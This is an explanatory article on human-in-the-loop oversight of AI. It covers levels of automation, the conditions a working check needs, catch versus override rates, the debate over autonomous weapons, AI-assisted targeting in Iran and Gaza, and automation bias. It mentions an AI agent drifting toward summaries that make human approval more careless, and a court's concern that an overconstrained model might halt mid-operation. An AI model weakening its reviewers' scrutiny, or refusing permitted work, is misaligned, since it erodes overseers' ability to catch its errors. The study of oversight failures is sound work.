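# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI and how people stop checking in practice

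## What "human in the loop" means and what a working check requires

Human-in-the-loop oversight means that a computer system's output takes effect only after a person approves it. For example, a loan officer confirms a refusal that a program proposed, or a programmer accepts a change before it enters a project. Governments, companies and armies offer this oversight in response to worries about artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, chatbot makers advise users to check the answers, and AI agents (systems that carry out many steps by themselves, using tools such as a command line or a browser) stop to ask for permission.

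Human-in-the-loop oversight depends on a reviewer, the person whose task is to check the AI's output, whatever their job title. Reviewers may do this well, badly or not at all, and the arrangement looks the same from outside. Nominal review is a review step that exists on paper but has almost no chance of changing the outcome. The term "human in the loop" is too imprecise for finding out how common nominal review is.

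### In, on and out of the loop

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify a person's role in a decision process by what happens if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop if the process produces no decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces a decision by default but the person can prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. In ordinary usage, people are out of the loop if the system decides and acts with nobody in a position to stop it.

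The same car can put its driver in, on and out of the loop. The driver is in the loop when the car waits for confirmation before changing lanes, and on the loop when the car picks a route that the driver can overrule. In an emergency, the car brakes faster than anyone could react, so the driver is in effect out of the loop at that moment, though a setting for the brakes' sensitivity would still give the driver some influence beforehand.

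A person in the loop makes a decision in every case. A person on the loop monitors the system and decides only when something looks wrong. A person out of the loop can at most choose the settings beforehand and review the log afterwards. Baum and Laux classify both of these activities as remote forms of being on the loop, since they shape what the system does next. That classification is reasonable, but this kind of oversight doesn't help someone whose claim the system has already refused.

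Baum and Laux accept that, under the causal definition, a mandatory sign-off puts the signatory in the loop, "however routine" it is. This is awkward, because someone who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day without reading is then fully in the loop. Whether the check is any good is a separate question that depends on the person's capacities, information and authority.

*AI and Human Oversight* (2025), which draws on EU guidelines from 2019, uses the terms differently. It describes human in the loop as real-time feedback that guides or corrects a system's outputs, reserves "on the loop" for low-risk systems, and adds "human in command" for ultimate authority. A driver who can grab the wheel is in the loop under these definitions but on the loop under Baum and Laux's. A company that promises "a human in the loop" may therefore mean that nothing happens without a person's approval, or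 only that someone could step in.

Organisations expect to move from the stricter arrangement to the looser one. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), practitioners agreed almost unanimously that human in the loop is the current default, and many anticipated a shift to on the loop. One of them, speaking of the energy industry, described building up confidence in a system until it became possible to "incrementally release the human". The exception was a defence case, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. (The weapons debate has its own standard, meaningful human control, for how much say a person must have over the use of force.)

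### Three jobs under one name

The phrase "human in the loop" is confusing partly because of its history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to three fields, each of which gave the person a different job.

In aviation, the person's job is to prevent unintended harm. A pilot watches an automatic system and steps in when it goes wrong, which requires noticing the problem unprompted. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the person became an authoriser. An officer approves or refuses a specific request, so noticing is easy but refusing is hard. In machine learning, the person supplies feedback. Baum and Laux give the example of an annotator whom a learning system repeatedly queries about the training examples it is least certain of. One wrong label among thousands does little damage, but one wrong authorisation can be irreversible.

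Mitchell and colleagues argue that the three jobs have now converged on the ordinary user of an AI agent. When a coding agent asks a programmer for permission to delete a directory, the programmer's decision whether to click "allow" is the last chance to prevent harm. Clicking also authorises the deletion and, if the developer trains on such signals, counts as evidence that the agent proposed the right thing. A careless click does all three jobs badly. Mitchell and colleagues worry that training on careless approvals could favour confident, easily skimmed summaries that make later approvals even more careless. They suggest this as a possible mechanism but do not measure it.

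### Levels of automation

Engineers had a finer scale long before AI agents existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers could share the remote control of undersea vehicles, and its ten levels of automation became the standard reference. Later writers usually present the scale as follows.

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
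|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Decide and act |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Choose one and act |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choose among those |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Take it or do something else |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approve or refuse |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time | Veto in time |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Read the report |
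| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if its own rules call for it | Wait |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Nothing |

Baum and Laux put the border between "in the loop" and "on the loop" at the step from level 5 to level 6. This is a single increment on the scale, but it changes what happens when the reviewer doesn't respond. At level 5, the process stops if the reviewer falls asleep, whereas at level 6 it continues.

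The scale describes a single decision, but most automated work involves more. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation. In a benefits office, for example, software might pull a claimant's payroll and bank records (information acquisition), compare them and compute a risk score (information analysis), recommend suspending payment (decision selection), and stop the transfer and send the letter (action implementation).

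If the office requires a caseworker to approve every suspension, it can truthfully claim level 5 for the decision. But the two earlier stages may still run at level 10, with software deciding which records count, so the caseworker approves a conclusion without having seen what it is based on. Assigning a single level to the whole system hides this difference between stages.

The jobs at the upper levels were already familiar in the early 1980s. The US National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) reported that, over the previous fifteen years, automation had created jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

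### Five conditions for a working check

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of a check to be reducing risk and derives four conditions from it. The person needs causal power (they can change the system or its effects), epistemic access (they know enough about the situation and what to do about it), self-control (they can decide on an action, follow through and stay attentive) and fitting intentions (they want to reduce the risk). *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) reaches a similar list by looking at organisations. It describes reviewers who lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives, and calls the result "fictional human oversight".

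Together, the two lists give five practical conditions: independent access to the facts, time, competence, authority to refuse, and a reason to care. Sterz and colleagues call the first and third of these epistemic access. In an office, self-control is roughly a matter of having enough time, since nobody can give a file proper attention in ten seconds.

Among the examples in Sterz and colleagues is a tool that assesses university applications and makes recommendations to the admissions committee. Imagine an officer who reviews those recommendations, and a German applicant with an average of 1.3. In Germany that is an excellent mark. The program has read it as a very poor one and recommends rejection. With all five conditions in place, the officer opens the transcript, spots the mistake and overrules the program. Then take the conditions away one at a time:

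- She has no sight of the transcript. Her screen shows a low score and a generated paragraph about weak academic results. She can check whether the paragraph fits the score, and it does. Mitchell and colleagues make the same point about AI agents: a human in the loop helps only if that person can "independently see into the loop".
- She has the transcript one click away, and three hundred files to finish by Friday.
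- She reads the transcript but has never seen a German one, and 1.3 looks poor to her too. Critics cited by Sterz and colleagues find a general irony here, since organisations buy such systems to outdo human judgement and then appoint the same humans to catch the errors.
- She spots the mistake and presses "disagree", but the committee works from the program's ranking regardless. Sterz and colleagues call such things "pseudo-options", and put broken stop buttons in the same class.
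- She could do everything right, but her department counts files per day. Agreeing takes one click; disagreeing takes a written justification and a conversation with her manager. She lets it go.

In all five versions, the applicant gets the same rejection and the file shows the same approval, with the officer's name and the date. If even one condition is missing, the review is only nominal.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome, and that effective oversight is this responsibility plus fitting intentions. If so, the officer who never saw the transcript, or whose objection had no effect, does not bear the responsibility that her name on the file implies. The blame clearly falls on her only in the last version, where she knew and let it go, and even then she shares it with whoever set the targets.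 *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more motivating work could make good intentions more likely. That seems plausible, but a more pleasant interface is unlikely to outweigh the pressure of a daily quota.

### Where the reading used to happen

The admissions officer checks one recommendation about one file, but a lot of AI output reaches its reader through an information pipeline, a chain of steps that gathers, sorts, summarises, writes or grades information before someone relies on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) lists seven states that information can pass through: collected, retrieved, transformed, inferred, generated, remembered and acted upon. After each change of state, it is again an open question whether the information is accurate.

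An official report makes a good illustration. The case here is invented. A food-safety agency publishes a yearly report on 400 factory inspections.

1. Source documents. Inspectors write 400 reports. At one dairy, two of the five samples spoiled on the way to the laboratory, and the inspector writes that she cannot rule out contamination. An analyst used to read all 400 reports and take notes.
2. AI summary. A model condenses each report to a line. For the dairy it produces "no contamination found", which is true of the three samples that survived. The analyst now reads the lines.
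3. AI draft. A model turns the lines into a chapter, with the sentence "Inspectors found no contamination at any dairy." A human author used to write the chapter and would go back to the notes whenever a sentence would not come out right. A colleague then traced the figures to their sources.
4. Sign-off. The head of the unit reads the draft, finds it clear and consistent, and signs. Her predecessor signed too, but after three other people had read the material.
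5. Reader. An official in another ministry relies on the sentence about dairies, or on an AI summary of it.

The inspector's doubt disappeared at step 2, and no later reader could recover it because each saw only what the previous step had produced. Kasneci and Kasneci call this "uncertainty laundering", in which weakly supported output becomes a polished document that no longer shows the uncertainty.

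The head of the unit was in the loop the whole time, but the reading that used to happen before drafts reached her had stopped. This can happen in several ways. The agency can drop a step, as when nobody opens the inspection reports because summaries exist. It can also cut the time for review, so that a draft the head used to have for two days now needs her signature by the afternoon.

A check can also weaken because the sample shrinks. Suppose a draft contains 200 factual claims, four of them wrong, and a colleague traces a random sample to the sources, recognising every error she looks at. If she traces 100 claims, she has about a 6% chance of missing all four errors. The chance rises to 65% if she traces 20 claims and 92% if she traces four. The same written procedure, "figures verified against sources on a sample basis", covers all three cases.

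The agency can also hand the tracing to a second model. If that model compares the draft with the summaries, the sentence about dairies passes, because the summary contains the same mistake. Finally, the agency can make approval automatic, so that the report goes out at five o'clock unless the head objects. This moves the process from level 5 to level 6, and in a workflow program it may take a single checkbox.

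### Catch rate and override rate

The five conditions can show that a check is bound to fail. They are much weaker at showing that one works, because they depend on words like "sufficient" and "suitable", and Sterz and colleagues set no threshold for how much time or knowledge is enough. Showing that a check works therefore also requires measurement.

A human check should be judged by its catch rate, the share of the system's errors that the reviewer detects and stops. Organisations can more easily measure the override rate, the share of the system's recommendations that the reviewer changes or rejects, whether or not they were wrong. Three imaginary offices, each with 100 recommendations to review, show how much the two rates can differ.

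| Office | Wrong recommendations | Recommendations the reviewer changes | Wrong ones among those | Override rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2% | 100% |
| B | 20 | 2 | 2 | 2% | 10% |
| C | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20% | 0% |

Offices A and B have the same override rate, but A's reviewer makes no mistakes, while B's signs off on eighteen errors. Office C looks the most vigilant but performs worst, because its reviewer overturns twenty correct recommendations and approves every wrong one.

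The relation between the two rates is simple. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly changes. The override rate *o* is then

*o* = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

An organisation that knows only its override rate, *o*, has one equation with three unknowns, so a low rate alone doesn't show whether the review works. Kasneci and Kasneci note that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be strong or the review may be a formality.

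If *e* is known from another source, such as an audit, the override rate *o* sets an upper limit on *c*. The second term cannot be negative, so *c* can be at most *o* divided by *e*. If an office's system is wrong 20% of the time and staff overrule it 2% of the time, they catch at most a tenth of the errors, even if every override is correct.

Measuring the catch rate requires a set of known errors. Kasneci and Kasneci, as well as Mitchell and colleagues, propose planting some in the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. The result applies only to the kinds of errors someone thought to plant. A missing caveat about two spoiled samples, for example, is much harder to plant and to find than a wrong total.

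## The debate over autonomous weapons and what it leaves out

The best-known argument about human review concerns weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves. American policy on these weapons does not require a human to stay in the loop, though news reports often say it does. Its requirement is looser, and it appears not to cover software that only proposes targets.

### What US policy requires

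The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (revised 2023), requires developers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase also appears in the original directive (US Department of Defense, 2012), and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, calls it a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations.

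The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target.

| Category | After activation, the weapon | The operator | Extra approval by senior officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only targets that an operator has selected | Selects each target or specific group | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets by itself | Can step in and stop it | Required, except mainly for defending bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks |
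| Other autonomous | Selects and engages targets by itself | Need do nothing further | Required, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |

An officer who selects one formation of enemy tanks and fires a homing missile at it is using a semi-autonomous weapon. An officer who sends a drone into a valley to attack any tank of a certain model is using an autonomous one, because a general class of targets does not count as a specific group. The first officer is in the loop. The second is on the loop if she can call the drone back, and out of it if she can't. The directive permits all of these arrangements, so it could not have required "a human in the loop".

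The Pentagon had practical reasons for this. Warships already carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles within seconds, and an officer who had to approve each shot would approve most of them too late. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government argued that no fixed level of human judgment suits every situation, so it preferred a flexible word like "appropriate".

Some of the directive's other requirements are more concrete. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions, against adversaries who try to defeat them. A weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, break off or request the operator's input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls. But the central sentence is about what the design allows. A separate clause tells users to act with "appropriate care" and within the law of war, so it also depends on what "appropriate"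 means.

The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on weapons, pointed out that the 2023 revision again left the phrase undefined. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguities in the 2012 version. Both criticisms seem fair, since an outsider would struggle to describe a weapon that clearly fails the standard.

### Meaningful human control and the UN talks

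Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the rival phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It argued that a person who presses a fire button in response to a computer prompt, with no real awareness of the situation, does not have such control. In a 2015 primer for CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre divided the idea into three elements: the operator makes an informed and conscious decision, has enough information to know that the attack is lawful, and has trained to use the weapon, which is itself properly tested.

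These elements resemble the conditions for a working check in an office and have the same weakness, because nobody has defined how much information is enough. "Meaningful" is as open to interpretation as "appropriate". But the phrase explicitly excludes merely pressing a button, and it covers the operator's actual situation as well as the weapon's design.

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The review conference of November 2026 was meant to decide whether the talks would become treaty negotiations. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed that they should, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. Around 100 countries wanted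 binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty, closely followed the last night of drafting. By his account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the draft began the week as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon it had become a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates could explain. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to "negotiate" and reportedly also to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both had been removed, and the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

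A group of government experts now has two years to develop this instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty remained possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations a month earlier. A binding treaty is still possible, as Nakamitsu said, but any one of the 128 parties can block it, and after more than ten years of talks no treaty rule specifically covers human control of weapons.

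### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the same question came up in a contract dispute. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The department wanted to put the models to "any lawful use". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) defined the latter as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets".

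He objected to such weapons mainly on practical grounds. He conceded that they "may prove critical" for national defence, but argued that today's AI systems are not reliable enough to run them. He also supported the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine, and listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the tasks Claude already did for the military.

The department answered by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that Amodei said had previously been reserved for American adversaries. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) confirmed that the designation letter had arrived on 4 March and announced a legal challenge. The challenge led to opposite rulings because the government had used two different laws. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. In September,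 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

The Washington majority took up Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's argument that a model's safeguards can themselves be a hazard. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges called it "deeply sobering" that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail. The factual basis was thin in places. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. The court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates.

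Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Both sides spent the year arguing about weapons with no human in the loop. Neither of Anthropic's two exceptions covers the software the military was using at the time, which proposed targets and left approval to an officer.

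### Seconds per target

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, two days after Amodei's first statement. American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence and presents it to planners. Claude was one component of the platform, and Defense One (2026) cautions against treating the chatbot as having run the campaign. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reports that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

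*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House figure of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These averages don't show how long anyone looked at a given target, because many teams work in parallel and staff may have prepared part of the list long before the war.

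Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, claimed that AI tools turn work that took hours or days "into seconds". In the same statement, quoted by DefenseScoop, he promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He was describing how fast the tools prepare the material, but the time that matters for oversight is how long the humans then take to decide.

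The most specific claim about how long people spend approving targets comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew partner Local Call, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said a system called Lavender scored Gaza's residents by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at its peak had marked some 37,000 people as suspects. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the target was a man. He said he added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval.

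According to these officers, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found the system right about 90% of the time, and then let staff adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence. If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 names, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking that a target is male would not catch any of the men marked by mistake. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could get through the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

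The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot test the officers' claims because the records are secret and the witnesses are unnamed. But both accounts of the checking could be true, since the military's denial is largely about its rules and the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war.

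Commentators quickly compared the Iran campaign with Gaza. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that the militaries of China, Russia, Ukraine and Britain have also built AI into their targeting, and argues that the Iran operations were new in their scale and pace.

### Where to put the human

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. The law of war requires the people who carry out an attack to distinguish fighters from civilians and to weigh expected civilian deaths against military gain. If a machine selected the target, it is possible that nobody did either, and a court would have trouble finding someone to hold responsible. A treaty would also be harder to change than a national policy, which a government can rewrite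 by itself.

A common objection to a treaty is that the most important states won't sign it. They are moving the other way. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) reports that Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026. But a ban can still affect how armies behave without them. Most states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997, outside the CCW and without the United States or Russia, and the ban still changed how armies behaved. Several European members announced in 2025 that they would leave, so support for a ban can also weaken. Verification is the harder problem. An inspector can recognise a mine, but a drone that waits for human approval may look identical to one that does not, and a software update could turn the first into the second.

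The American position, which has much in its favour, puts the judgment earlier, in design and command. Engineers decide what the weapon can recognise, testers decide whether it is fit for use, and a commander decides where it operates and for how long. Together these choices probably determine who gets hurt more than anything an operator does in the last seconds. The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran* makes the related point that targeting software works only because of decades of investment in infrastructure and skilled personnel.

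A judgment made in advance depends on a forecast of what the weapon will meet. A commander who approves a target area in January doesn't see the family that moves into it in March. And since the Pentagon has never defined "appropriate" human judgment, only the officials who approve the weapons can tell whether there was enough of it.

Others doubt that having a human make the final decision to fire protects anyone. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. If his account is accurate, the Lavender officer was in this position. He could have refused a name, but he had no basis for doing so. His approval made a human responsible for the strike, but it was not a real check on the target. On this argument, a rule that requires such approvals may do harm, because it reassures the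 public and shifts responsibility to a junior officer.

The usual counterexample is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when early-warning satellites reported five American missiles. He correctly judged the alarm false and reported it as such, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles and partly because ground radar showed nothing. Petrov had a second source of information, some minutes to think and enough authority to reject the alarm. He also worked several steps before any decision to fire, at the point where the Soviet command received its information. The case is good evidence that a person can stop a catastrophe, and it suggests that the best place for that person may be well before the firing decision.

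### Before the target reaches the officer

All of these debates are about selecting targets and firing weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if software finds and identifies potential targets, alerts the operator to them and ranks those already selected, as long as the operator decides which to select. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, but the 2012 version did not state this exclusion explicitly. A program that assembles a target list fires nothing, so it appears to be excluded.

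The effects became visible on the first day of the Iran war, when two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg reported that 123 children died, while a UN-backed mission put the total death toll at more than 150 people and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so what follows relies on officials who spoke to Bloomberg, whose account other outlets repeat.

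The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian military compound. Walls and separate entrances later divided it from the base, and a playground was added. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, satellite images showed changes going back almost a decade, and an intelligence analyst noted some of them as early as 2019. The analyst recorded this in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

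As in the invented food-safety report, a doubt recorded close to the source was not passed on with the conclusion. An officer who later opened the file would have found a site labeled as military in a database that other officers trusted. If she had checked the target against the database, the two would have matched.

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* adds from Bloomberg's account that some staff at the regional command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir has replied that it is not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in it, and that nothing shows its software caused the failure. Both accounts can be correct, in which case each side left the checking of old intelligence to the other. The officials also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and the order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left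 less time to finalise targets. Afterwards Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and catch errors that human reviewers had missed.

None of this shows that a machine decided to attack a school, and the published accounts don't claim that one did. David Petraeus, a retired general with no reported role in the inquiry, said in October that he believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If he is right, the strike was consistent with Cooper's promise that humans make the final decisions, and it would probably also have passed Anthropic's test, because a person was in the loop. Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the Minab strike exposed a familiar danger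 of semi-autonomous warfare, a category for which the directive requires no extra review.

A ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented the strike, since the reported failure occurred in a database years before anyone launched a missile. A rule about information might have helped, such as requiring someone to look at a recent image of every site before approving it as a target. The same kind of rule would apply equally well to a benefits office that suspends payments based on an old address.

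### Why weapons took the attention

The public debate settled on weapons anyway, probably because the harm they cause is easier to report. A missile strike on a school happens on a known date and leaves bodies and photographs. Someone who is wrongly refused a benefit gets a letter, and may never learn that software picked the records behind the decision. Such refusals can harm far more people without producing any one event that journalists could report.

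Diplomats could also take the question to the CCW, where national delegations already met and usually regulated one kind of weapon at a time. Campaigners could plan their work around its calendar. Rules for human review in courts, welfare offices and software companies, by contrast, are scattered across many national laws and regulators, and no conference brings them together.

Weapons seem to offer a clear moment of decision, when either a person or a machine pulls the trigger, so the question is easy to put into a slogan or a treaty draft. Office work rarely has such a moment, because a decision takes shape over several steps before a manager signs it. Minab suggests that much military targeting is now decided in steps too.

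## Why people who check reliable machines stop finding errors

An officer who approves targets and a caseworker who approves benefit decisions both look for mistakes in the output of a system that is usually right. Psychologists and engineers studied this kind of work in cockpits and control rooms decades before chatbots, and they came to expect people to do it badly. Some of their explanations concern human attention, while others are arithmetic and would apply even to a reviewer who never got tired.

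### Watching a machine that works

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants that a computer ran while an operator stood by for emergencies. Designers who thought operators unreliable had automated whatever they could and left people "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", including watching the computer.

Bainbridge thought that nobody could monitor a machine for rare faults, because experiments by Norman Mackworth had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm therefore has to monitor the machine, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. A classic way to make operators look was to have them write down the readings, but Bainbridge pointed out that people "can write down numbers without noticing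 what they are".

Mackworth's volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial. Reading loan files is less monotonous, so the half-hour limit probably doesn't apply to office work. The point about written readings still applies, because a reviewer can tick an approval box without noticing what she approved.

Automation can also hide a fault from a person who is paying attention. Bainbridge described automatic controllers that compensate for a developing problem, so the readings look normal until the process is beyond control. She wanted these systems to "fail obviously". Language models are poor at this, because a wrong paragraph usually reads as smoothly as a right one.

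A person who notices a fault still has to understand it. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has only been watching lacks that feel in an emergency. Endsley and Kiris (1995) called the result the out-of-the-loop performance problem. They had an expert system take over a navigation task and then made it fail. Participants with less situation awareness (an understanding of what is going on and what is likely to happen next) took longer to make decisions afterwards. The amount of control people had kept made a major difference. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the problem was the shift from actively working on information to passively receiving it.

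The same difference could arise in a benefits office. A caseworker who put a file together might remember that one payslip looked odd, while a colleague who reads only the finished recommendation would have no such memory. But the experiment measured how fast people recovered from a failure, so it is weaker evidence about whether they would notice an error.

### Errors of omission and commission

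In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka distinguished two errors that people make with an automated aid. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. A caseworker makes an omission error if she pays a fraudulent claim because the software did not flag it, and a commission error if she suspends an honest claimant because the software told her to.

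Skitka had 80 students fly simulated flights in which they tracked a target and watched gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. She told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, and students without it missed 0.18. The aid gave a wrong instruction on six other events, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions.

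Excessive trust doesn't explain this well, since the students thought the aid was about 82% reliable when it was 94% reliable. Overall, they gave about 89 correct responses out of 100 with the aid and 84 without it. But when the aid failed, those using it were much worse at noticing events for themselves. An airline that looked only at the total would miss this.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of this kind in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and explained the results mainly in terms of attention. Complacency, or monitoring a machine too little, appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice or miss what it did not flag, also affects both groups, whether people work alone or in teams. Training and instructions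 do not prevent it.

A person with several things to do moves her attention away from the one that rarely goes wrong. This is usually sensible, so complacency looks less like a character flaw. This shift in attention also suggests that a check will work worst where an organisation adds it to someone's existing job, as offices tend to do.

### Rare errors

People also miss rare things more often than common ones. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for a tool among other objects, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did.

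Boredom may be part of the reason, but signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of such decisions, predicts a drop even for a perfectly alert person. Suppose that each item gives a reviewer an impression of how suspicious it looks. Correct items score 0 on average and wrong ones score *d*, with random variation of standard deviation 1 around both averages. She rejects every item that scores above some threshold. If a proportion *p* of items are wrong, and she wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting missed errors and false alarms equally, her best threshold is

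threshold = *d*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) / *d*

The rarer errors are, the more suspicious an item must look to be worth rejecting. The results below are for *d* = 2 and 1,000 items.

| Share of items that are wrong | Wrong items | Errors caught | False alarms | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 421 | 79 | 84% |
| 10% | 100 | 46 | 16 | 46% |
| 2% | 20 | 3 | 2 | 17% |

The reviewer's eyesight, knowledge and concentration are the same in all three rows. She catches fewer errors only because she has correctly learned that most suspicious-looking items are fine.

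She could keep her old threshold, which would be the right choice at a 2% error rate if a missed error mattered 49 times as much as a false alarm. She would again catch 84% of the errors, or about 17, but she would also reject about 155 correct items, about nine for each error she caught. A manager who saw that record would probably ask her to reject fewer items.

The rarity of errors matters less when they are easy to see. If wrong items stood out twice as clearly (*d* = 4), the best threshold at a 2% error rate would still catch 85% of them. Garbled text stands out this clearly, but a fluent sentence that leaves out two spoiled samples doesn't.

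### Twenty-nine seconds per item

If an office receives 1,000 items a day and each takes three minutes to check properly, it needs 50 hours of checking a day. A single reviewer working eight hours would have about 29 seconds per item.

Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 items are wrong. A three-minute check that catches 90% of errors would miss two of them, while a 29-second check that catches 15% would miss 17. The 15% is an assumption, but it is close to the roughly 14% that a reviewer could expect to catch in the same time by checking 160 items properly and approving the other 840 unread.

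The office's records won't show this, because the office will find about 18 errors a day with proper checks and only about three with hurried ones.

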